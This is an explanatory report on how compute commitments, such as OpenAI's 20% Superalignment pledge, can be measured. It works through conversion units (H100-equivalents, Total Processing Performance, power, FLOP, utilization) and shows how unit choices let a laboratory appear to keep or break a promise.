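# Measuring compute contributions and compliance across different hardware

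## Promises about compute and what must be measured to check them

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, which AI companies buy or rent in large numbers. The amount of compute a company puts into an activity strongly affects how fast that activity can advance, so companies and policy researchers have started to word promises in terms of compute. A compute-use commitment is a promise to devote, contribute or limit a stated amount or share of compute for a stated purpose and period. To check one, somebody has to add up chips of different ages and speeds, some owned and some rented by the hour. The total depends on the unit, so the same use of chips can keep a promise when measured in one unit and break it when measured in another.

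### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known commitment of this kind dates from 5 July 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated “20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years” to the problem.

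OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Instead, it used the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

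One of those sources added that OpenAI had never set a clear metric for the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the last. If OpenAI had secured *C* chips by July 2023 and kept them for four years, 20% in each year would come to 0.8*C* of the 4*C* chip-years available, while 5% in each year would come to 0.2*C*, a quarter as much. The back-loaded version would also come to 0.2*C*, but the fourth year would have to supply 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points, and nobody could prove a breach until that year was well under way. The word “secured” is also ambiguous, since a company may have chips running in its data centres and many more on order.

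Four people told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the actual share had been 1 to 2%, according to their April 2026 *New Yorker* article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* They also reported that most of it was on “the oldest cluster with the worst chips”, which OpenAI disputes. Both investigations found that the team got a small fraction of what its members expected, but they may share some sources, so they are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because a share of 1 to 2% is well below both 20% a year and 5% a year, but the back-loaded reading allows that pace early on.

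The complaint about old chips matters because a team with the slowest 2% of a company's chips has less than 2% of the company's computing capacity. If a source gives a percentage without a unit, an outsider cannot tell whether it refers to chips or computing capacity.

OpenAI has also contested which teams' work the pledge covered. In July 2024 five US senators asked the company whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of “its computing resources” to research on AI safety, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He said the pledge was for safety work across the company and was never meant for a single team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, likewise wrote that the 20% was for “safety efforts across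 the entire company”, in a post reproduced by the broadcaster NDTV.

The original wording partly supports OpenAI. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected “many teams to contribute”, so the Superalignment team had no exclusive claim to the compute. But in the same announcement it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation and bias. The most natural reading therefore counts research on superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company, but not everyday product safety. Altman's phrase covers both, which makes 20% much easier to reach.

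The denominator also changed. Kwon's letter still referred to resources that OpenAI had already secured, but the senators' question and Altman's post left out that qualification. A reader of either would think the promise covered a fifth of everything OpenAI has, which is a far larger promise than a fifth of what it had in July 2023 because its compute keeps growing.

### Units, capacity and use

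Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. People often confuse the two units because their abbreviations look alike.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. An hour at that speed would yield about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Real workloads stay below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak possible operations that it actually performs. At 40% utilization, an H100 yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

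A chip-hour is one AI chip held for one hour, whether busy or idle. It is a cruder measure but a more convenient one, because cloud providers bill by it and a company can get the figure from its own scheduling records. However, an hour on an old, slow chip counts as much as an hour on a new, fast one. Multiplying the hours of each chip type by a conversion factor adjusts for this. A common factor is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100.

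A promise about compute can refer to capacity, which is what the chips could do, or to use, which is what they did. OpenAI's phrase about compute it had “secured” describes capacity, and so does most of what Kahn's sources told him, since they spoke of budgets and refused requests. A team with a fifth of a company's capacity can account for much less than a fifth of its use if its chips sit idle while it prepares experiments. A team with a small budget can account for a larger share of use than of capacity if it runs jobs during hours that other teams leave free. Commitments about capacity are easier to check because chips are physical objects that somebody has paid for, but commitments about use are closer to what most people care about, which is whether the research took place.

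### Four kinds of commitment

OpenAI's pledge is a commitment to a share, meaning that at least a set fraction of total compute will go to a chosen purpose. An auditor must count different things to check other kinds of promise.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute used for capabilities research, the work that makes AI models more able. In its example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute if unrestrained. Under the cap it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log the chip type and GPU-hours of each workload, weight the hours by chip type, sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the result. The incentive in setting the weights is the reverse of the one under a promised share, because a company under a cap gains if the fast chips that do its capabilities research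 count for little.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that government and industry found a consortium to develop technology for checking how AI chips are used. Researchers need hardware that they can test, tamper with and break, so AI companies and large cloud providers would contribute machines instead of money. The institute notes that one state-of-the-art server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. If the consortium ever asked its members for equal contributions, it would need a common measure for one company's older servers and another's new rack.

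The same think tank provides an example of reallocation, a promise to move compute from one purpose to another. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development, that is, to control how fast AI systems come to do AI research themselves. IFP thought the term too vague and proposed a conditional version, in which policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources out of that research and into either wider use of existing AI or work on safety and society's resilience. IFP wants a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write guidelines in advance, including plans for how companies would move researchers and compute,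 but it does not ask anyone to commit to reallocation now.

Reallocation is the hardest of the four to check, because an auditor must compare how compute was divided before and after. In a company whose fleet is growing, safety research can double while capabilities research loses nothing, so an auditor who looked only at the safety figure would wrongly conclude that the promise had been kept. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute for safety from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Early safety work with compute taken from customers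 lowers it to 51%, within a percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that two reallocations can look alike in safety compute, and even in risk, while differing in who loses compute and when new capabilities arrive.

| Kind | The operator keeps the promise if | What favours the operator |
|---|---|---|
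| Share | compute for the purpose ÷ total compute is at least the promised fraction | a high conversion factor for the chips it assigns to the purpose |
| Cap | compute for the restricted work ÷ total compute is at most the ceiling | a low factor for the chips that do the restricted work |
| Pool | its contribution, in the common unit, reaches its quota | a high factor for the chips it gives away |
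| Reallocation | the old purpose loses, and the new one gains, the promised amount against a baseline | a baseline that overstates what the old purpose had |

### What the wording has to settle

A commitment of any of these kinds must specify a numerator, a denominator, a period, a unit, and the evidence that an outsider will accept. The numerator is the compute that counts towards the purpose or against the ceiling, and the denominator is the total it is compared with. Only a pool quota in absolute terms needs no denominator.

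*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Claude developer Anthropic, presents three measurements for tracking AI development, one of which is how a laboratory allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because Anthropic's denominator is research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development took half of a company's compute, 6% of it would be 3% of the whole.

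The numerator depends just as much on what a laboratory counts, in this case as safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to compute. A laboratory that had this overhead on everything it ran, and counted it as safety work, would be putting a sixth of its compute into safety without doing any research.

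Anthropic's period is one week, which may be atypical, especially if the company chooses the week afterwards. A four-year period, as in OpenAI's pledge, averages out unusual weeks but delays the judgment of whether the company kept its promise. The start can also be tied to an event. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) suggests that companies give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI models reach a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests. ptd gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. This kind of trigger adapts to the speed of progress, but it adds a second quantity that the parties can dispute.

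Drafters most often forget to specify the unit. *Our latest work*, the list of publications by the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 result that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year when measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold when measured in agentic inference, the running of AI models that carry out tasks in many steps. If a company had promised to no more than triple its capacity over that year and its fleet had grown at these rates, it would have kept its promise by the first measure and broken it by the second.

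Kahn had to rely on evidence from people who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or equity. Anthropic's figure is better evidence because the company can see its own records, but it is still the company's estimate of its own conduct. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor such metrics from inside the company. IFP recommends that companies publish breakdowns of their actual compute use, from model training to commercial service, but it opposes requiring this by law. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would allow a stronger check, because an auditor could trace a published percentage back to individual workloads.

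### An example fleet

The following example compares units using a hypothetical laboratory. The laboratory owns 10,000 A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, and 10,000 H100s. It rents another 10,000 chips, the newer GB200s, from a cloud provider. Each GB200 module contains two GPUs, and "chip" here means one GPU. The laboratory has all 30,000 chips for a full year. It has promised to devote 20% of its compute to safety research, without specifying the unit, and it assigns its safety researchers all of the A100s and no other chips.

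The safety researchers have 10,000 of 30,000 chips, or 33%. Their share of chip-hours is also 33%, at 87.6 million out of 262.8 million for the year. The laboratory seems to have given them well over what it promised.

Small changes in how the laboratory counts its chips alter the safety share. If it counted each GB200 module as one chip, its total would fall to 25,000 and the safety share would rise to 40%. If it left out the rented chips, arguing that it had promised a share only of what it owned, the share would be 50%. Measuring use instead can lower the share. If the A100s were busy half the time and the other chips all the time, the safety researchers would account for 5,000 of every 25,000 busy chip-hours, or exactly 20%.

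None of these variants takes account of speed. Let *a*, *h* and *g* be the conversion factors for the A100, the H100 and the GB200. Since the laboratory has equal numbers of each, the safety share of its capacity is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *h* + *g*),

and this reaches 20% only if *h* + *g* is no more than 4*a*. An H100 and a GB200 together, in other words, may count for at most four A100s. If each of the newer chips were worth two A100s, the laboratory would stand exactly at 20%. In any unit that puts their average value higher than that, it has broken its promise.

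## Converting chips by their rated speed

The example laboratory keeps its promise only if an H100 and a GB200 together count for no more than four A100s. The quickest way to check is to compare the peak speeds that chip makers publish. Independent researchers and the US government have both built conversion factors from these ratings.

### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips that large designers have shipped, gives its totals in H100-equivalents (H100e). For a group of identical chips the formula is

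H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ one H100's).

"8-bit" means that each number takes up 8 bits in the chip, and "dense" means that the rating excludes any speed gained by skipping multiplications by zero. The H100's rating is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, so its conversion factor is 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed roughly 700,000 Trainium2s for Anthropic at a campus in Indiana by the end of 2025. These count as about 470,000 H100e. Nvidia's GB200, rated at about 5,000 trillion operations per second, has a factor of 2.53. Google's TPUv7 has a factor of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

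Epoch AI chose a reference chip because a number of H100s is easier to picture than a total of operations per second. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, developers now widely use that format to run models and the major laboratories also use it to train them.

A chip's rated speed is calculated by multiplication, without running the chip. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Each can perform 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock can reach 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives about 989 trillion operations per second, which matches the 16-bit rating in *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. This rating is an upper limit on the chip's speed. Nvidia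 notes that its peak rates for the A100 assume the boost clock, a top speed that a chip cannot always hold under a long, heavy load.

Nvidia's *A100 Datasheet* lists 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for the A100, which gives it a factor of 0.315. The safety researchers' share of the example fleet is then

0.315 ÷ (0.315 + 1 + 2.53) = 8.2%.

By this measure the laboratory has clearly broken its promise. For every A100 the safety researchers have, the rest of the laboratory has an H100 and a GB200, which together are worth about eleven A100s. A 20% share for safety would allow the rest only four. The safety researchers have a third of the chips but only about 3,150 of the fleet's 38,450 H100e, and they would need about 7,690 to reach 20%. The laboratory could make up the difference by also giving them roughly 1,800 of its 10,000 GB200s.

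### Number formats

Chips can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. A format with more bits is more precise but takes more storage and more work to process. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits as new hardware supports them. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. For example, the A100's dense ratings are 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits.

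This doubling does not change the conversion factors as long as every chip in the fleet benefits equally. At 16 bits, the A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 989 trillion, and the GB200 would be rated at about 2,500 trillion if it follows the usual pattern. The safety share is again 8.2%. Epoch AI likewise says that its choice of format does not affect the comparison between chips in most cases.

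The exceptions occur when one chip has a format that another lacks. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's newer generation, which includes the GB200, does. If the laboratory rated each chip in its fastest format, the A100 would count for 1,248 trillion operations per second, the H100 for 1,979 trillion and the GB200 for about 10,000 trillion, assuming the GB200's 4-bit speed is double its 8-bit speed. The safety share would then be 9.4%, slightly higher than before but still less than half of what the laboratory promised.

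Counting each chip in its fastest format reduces the H100's share of the fleet the most. The 10,000 H100s make up 26% of the fleet at 8 bits but only 15% by this method. If the laboratory had given its safety researchers the H100s instead of the A100s, it would have kept its promise as measured in H100e but broken it as measured by the fastest-format method.

Even the A100's fastest format is open to dispute. Another edition of Nvidia's datasheet lists no speeds for formats below 8 bits. An auditor using that edition would rate the A100 at only 624 trillion operations per second, and the safety share would fall to 4.9%.

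The 8-bit rating has a similar problem, because 8-bit numbers can be whole numbers (INT8) or have a fractional part (FP8). The A100's 624 trillion is an INT8 rating, and its datasheet lists no FP8 speed. Epoch AI accepts either kind and, as its *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, uses the 16-bit speed for chips that support neither. If an agreement accepted only FP8 and had the same fallback, the A100 would count at 312 trillion, its factor would halve to 0.16, and the safety share would be 4.3%.

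This reading has some basis, because an agreement that promised a share of "8-bit FLOP/s" would, taken literally, exclude integer arithmetic. The reading would also suit some research better. A team that trains models in 16-bit arithmetic gets no benefit from the A100's integer circuits, so the relevant speed for its work is 312 trillion operations per second.

### Sparse ratings and shared names

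Nvidia publishes two speeds for most number formats, and one is exactly double the other. Its recent chips can skip half of the multiplications in a neural network if two in every group of four of the network's numbers are zero. Nvidia calls the doubled figure "effective" speed because it includes the skipped multiplications. A network without this pattern of zeros gets only the lower speed, called the dense speed.

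The doubled figure is easy to mistake for the ordinary one. Nvidia's (2020) datasheet for A100 servers lists 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for eight chips, with an asterisk pointing to the note "With sparsity". The dense rating is 624 trillion per chip, or about 5,000 trillion for all eight.

The same number can also appear in different rows of a datasheet. On the A100's, 624 trillion is both the dense 8-bit speed and the sparse 16-bit speed, and 1,248 trillion is both the dense 4-bit speed and the sparse 8-bit speed. The H100's dense 8-bit rating, 1,979 trillion, is also twice its dense 16-bit rating. Someone who copies a familiar number from the wrong row can be off by a factor of two without noticing.

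If the laboratory used sparse ratings for all three chips, every figure would double and the shares would stay the same. But it could raise its reported safety share considerably by mixing sparse and dense ratings. With the sparse 8-bit rating for the A100 and dense ratings for the others, the share rises to 15%. With the A100's sparse 4-bit rating (2,496 trillion) and dense 8-bit ratings for the H100 and the GB200, it rises to 26%. The laboratory would then appear to have kept its promise, and each rating would be correct for its format. An agreement can prevent this with one line requiring dense ratings in the same format for every chip and naming the substitute for any chip that lacks the format.

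One product name can also cover chips that differ in ways their rated speed doesn't reflect. Nvidia has sold the A100 in four versions, with two memory sizes and two ways of attaching the chip to a server. Nvidia rates all four at the same speed, so they have the same conversion factor. But their maximum power ranges from 250 to 400 watts, and the fastest memory moves data about 30% faster than the slowest, so the versions may perform quite differently on work that depends on moving data.

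The GB200's factor of 2.53 applies to each GPU, not to the two-GPU module. If the example laboratory's inventory listed its 5,000 modules, an auditor could easily multiply that number by 2.53 by mistake. The GB200s would then come to 12,650 H100e instead of 25,300, and the calculated safety share would rise from 8.2% to 12.2%, in the laboratory's favour.

### Total Processing Performance

The US government also needs to compare chips that work in different formats, because it restricts exports of fast AI chips to China and some other countries. Its unit is Total Processing Performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that the Commerce Department's export-control agency issued in October of that year:

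TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula contains a 2. For most purposes, TPP is the dense speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits.

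The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992 at 16 bits, 624 × 8 = 4,992 at 8 bits, and 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 at 4 bits. The score stays the same because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, and the GB200 about 40,000. Dividing these scores by the H100's gives the same factors as before, so the safety share measured in TPP is also 8.2%.

The agreement does not hold for some formats. At 64 bits, which scientific simulations often need, the A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 1,248. The rule therefore uses the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format. It also specifies the dense rating for chips that have both dense and sparse ratings, and uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. These three provisions remove most of the choices that let the example laboratory change its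 share from 4% to 26%.

TPP also avoids the penalty to the H100 that comes from counting each chip in its fastest format. The GB200's 4-bit speed may be twice its 8-bit speed, but TPP gives each 4-bit operation half the weight, so the extra format doesn't raise the GB200's rating. This assumes that an operation on half as many bits is worth half as much, which is a reasonable convention but not always true. If a model answers questions just as well in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, a company that runs it on GB200s gets up to twice the output from the same chips. Unlike the fastest-format rule, TPP doesn't count this gain.

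A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the 2023 controls, as do some slower chips with enough performance for their area. In the rule's examples, a chip reaches this threshold at 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

TPP is still part of US law, under a rule that took effect in November 2023. In February 2025, a month after issuing further controls on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected the licence table of the entry that contains the formula. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule in force since 15 January 2026, officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below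 6,500 gigabytes per second and the exporter meets several other conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the GB200's TPP is almost twice the limit. The regulations also require exporters of AI hardware to state the total TPP of all the chips in each item, according to a copy on the website CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 26 August 2026.

These rules bind exporters and do not specify how a laboratory should measure compliance with its own promises. But a company and an auditor could adopt the formula by reference, which would give them a definition that government lawyers and chip makers have already examined.

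A promise that runs for several years should also say what happens if the government replaces the unit it is measured in, since that could happen before the promise ends. Before 2006, US export controls measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials gave up the measure after several departments concluded that it could not keep up with changes in computer design. It rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equivalent to specialised supercomputers that mattered much more for national security.

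### Measuring the fleet by power

Companies often describe their computing capacity in terms of electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. To convert these figures to H100e, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had acquired chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. It then divided the power for each type of chip by the power one chip of that type needs in a typical server. The result for the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

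For servers, Epoch AI uses 812.5 watts per A100, 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200. These figures include each chip's portion of everything else in the server. With them as conversion factors, the safety researchers' share of the example fleet is

812.5 ÷ (812.5 + 1,275 + 1,833) = 20.7%.

By this measure, the laboratory has kept its promise, although neither the chips nor who has them has changed. An A100 uses almost half as much power as a GB200 but has only an eighth of its rated speed. A GB200 server therefore supports about 3.6 times as many operations per second per watt as an A100 server.

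The margin is thin, and it disappears if the laboratory counts only the power of the chips. The most powerful version of the A100 draws at most 400 watts and the H100 at most 700, and Epoch AI's figures imply a maximum of about 1,200 watts for the GB200. With these figures, the safety share is 17.4%. If the A100s were the 250-watt version, the share would be under 12%, although their rated speed would be the same. A promise about power must therefore specify whether the power is measured at the chip, the server or the building.

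| Unit | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Safety share | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | yes |
| H100e (dense 8-bit speed) | 0.315 | 1 | 2.53 | 8.2% | no |
| H100e, with the A100 at its 16-bit speed | 0.16 | 1 | 2.53 | 4.3% | no |
| Fastest dense format, trillion operations per second | 1,248 | 1,979 | about 10,000 | 9.4% | no |
| Total Processing Performance | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 40,000 | 8.2% | no |
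| Sparse 4-bit speed for the A100, dense 8-bit for the rest | 2,496 | 1,979 | about 5,000 | 26% | yes |
| Maximum chip power, watts | 400 | 700 | about 1,200 | 17.4% | no |
| Server power, watts | 812.5 | 1,275 | 1,833 | 20.7% | yes |

OpenAI's growth shows the same gap in a real fleet. During 2025 its compute grew about 3.2-fold in gigawatts. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it grew about 4.5-fold in H100e, from 384,000 to 1.74 million, because many of the new chips did more work per watt. The size of the gap is uncertain because a second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, which would make the growth slower.

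For a promise about compute, rated speed is a better measure than power. Safety researchers could do far less computing with 20% of a laboratory's power in old servers than with 20% in new ones. A laboratory that reports its safety allocation in megawatts without listing the chips may be hiding that difference, intentionally or not. Power measures how much electricity and data-centre space the researchers have received, so a laboratory could reasonably use it if it had promised them a fifth of its data centres.

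### The case for rated speed

The main advantage of rated speed is that outsiders can check it. Epoch AI maintains a free database of more than 180 AI chips, compiled largely from manufacturers' datasheets. Anyone who knows how many chips of each type a company has can calculate its capacity in a few minutes, without access to the company's software or records of what it ran. Power is harder to determine for some chips. Epoch AI had to estimate Trainium2's server power, for example, because Amazon has not published official specifications for it.

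Ratings are also difficult to falsify. Under the January 2026 export rule, an independent US laboratory must confirm the TPP and other specifications of the chips in each shipment, which it may do by testing a sample. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which helps when different chips share one name. Manufacturers also have a reason not to exaggerate a chip's speed to impress buyers, because doing so would raise its TPP and could push it over an export threshold.

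Some rules and promises need no rating because they compare each type of chip only with itself. The same rule limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to 50% of what the company has shipped of that product to customers in the United States, so officials can simply count chips. A laboratory could similarly promise its safety researchers a fifth of every type of chip it has. The safety share would then be 20% in every unit in the table, provided that the laboratory treated chips of the same type in the same way. However, researchers might have to take some chips they do not want.

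Epoch AI calls operations per second the most useful measure of an AI chip, but an imperfect proxy for real performance. Memory is one reason. The fastest version of the A100 has only 32% of the H100's rated speed, but moves data to and from memory at about 61% of the H100's rate. The H200 and H100 both have a conversion factor of exactly 1, yet in August 2025 customers paid about $1.60 an hour for an H200 and $1.30 for an H100, according to SemiAnalysis survey figures cited by Epoch AI. Customers evidently valued something about the H200 that its rated speed does not reflect.

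The rating is also the same whether a chip is busy, idle or not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 but had only about 3.4 million in operation, because new chips take months to install. A laboratory could therefore give its safety researchers 20% of the H100e it owned when most of that share was not yet installed.

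## Counting the operations a workload performed

A chip's rated speed does not show whether it is in use, so an auditor checking a commitment about compute use needs to know how many operations the chips performed. Engineers can calculate this number from hardware records or from the AI model's design, and the two results often differ.

### Two ways to count

The hardware method uses the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization:

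operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, estimates the operations used to train OpenAI's image model ImageGPT by multiplying chip time, rated speed and utilization. Training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations. It puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50%, and at 50% the total would be 1.35 × 10^22.

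The model method needs no information about chips. A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations. The total is therefore

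operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The formula omits part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

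Suppose the example laboratory trains a model with 160 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using its 10,000 H100s for 900 hours. The run takes 6 × (1.6 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 operations by the formula. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 3.2 × 10^25 operations in that time. If the laboratory's monitoring shows 40% utilization, they performed 1.28 × 10^25, a third more than the formula gives.

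### Recomputation and the two kinds of utilization

Both figures can be correct. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often store only some and recalculate the rest. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes this recomputation as trading more computation for less memory. If the laboratory repeats every forward pass once, its chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. This accounts for the whole difference in the example, and the extra operations do not make the model more capable.

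Engineers distinguish these figures with two measures of utilization. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the model's training requires, excluding repeats, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the number of operations the chips performed, including repeats, divided by the same peak number. The example run has an MFU of 30% and an HFU of 40%. If a report gives "40% utilization" without specifying which measure it uses, the figure could therefore refer to two quite different amounts of training.

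A company might use the formula to declare a run of 10^25 operations. Its chips would have performed 1.33 × 10^25 if they repeated every forward pass once, and 1.5 × 10^25 if they also repeated half of that work a second time, as a more aggressive memory-saving scheme might require. An inspector who saw only the chips' activity could mistake the surplus for an undeclared workload.

The methods also give different counts when chips do more than run training passes. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on the result took only about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

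The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example that suggests a similar gap. The developer of an unnamed model with one billion parameters reported 370,000 hours on H100s, and the Commission assumed 50% utilization, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any model for which the Commission gives a token count. Either utilization was far below 50% or the chips spent much of their time on something other than this model's training passes.

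Differences this large seem unusual. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both methods, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that regulators require both estimates and take the geometric mean, which is about 18% above the lower estimate when the two differ by that factor.

If an auditor can use only one method, the choice depends on what the auditor can see. Epoch AI prefers the model method because an outsider usually has to guess the utilization. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because companies are more willing to reveal chip-hours than a model's design. The hardware method is also more practical for a whole laboratory, which may run thousands of experiments on models of different designs. Its main weakness is that current tools cannot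 measure utilization separately for two jobs on the same chip. If a safety experiment shares a GPU with a commercial workload, the laboratory needs another rule for dividing the operations.

### Time held or work done

The safety researchers in the example fleet have 10,000 A100s, which amounts to 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, the chips perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations a year. At 20% utilization, they perform half as many in the same number of chip-hours.

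| Utilization of the safety researchers' chips | Utilization of all other chips | Safety share of chip-hours | Safety share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 33% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% | 15% |

The safety researchers would have to run their chips at 2.8 times everyone else's utilization to account for 20% of the laboratory's operations. They might manage that if the rest of the laboratory were very inefficient, but that would not be a sensible way for a company to keep its promise.

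An agreement can credit a company either for the time its safety researchers hold chips, which may be adjusted for chip speed, or for the work the chips do. Time held reflects what the company gives up, because nobody else can use a chip while the safety researchers have it. But a company credited for time can get full credit for chips it hands over before the researchers have anything ready to run on them, or for machines whose slow network connections keep utilization low.

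If the agreement instead credits the operations performed, idle chips earn no credit, so the company has a reason to make sure researchers can use what they receive. But it also has a reason to perform unnecessary operations. It could recompute results that it has enough memory to store, or rerun finished experiments. A researcher who found a way to do an experiment with half the operations would halve the company's credit for it. Work that involves many short experiments, with pauses while people study the results, would also earn little credit even if it were valuable.

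A cap reverses these incentives. If it limits the chip-hours spent on capabilities research, a company can double the work it does under the cap by raising utilization from 20% to 40%. Raising utilization doesn't help under a cap on operations, but the company will want to count operations by the formula, because it leaves out recomputation.

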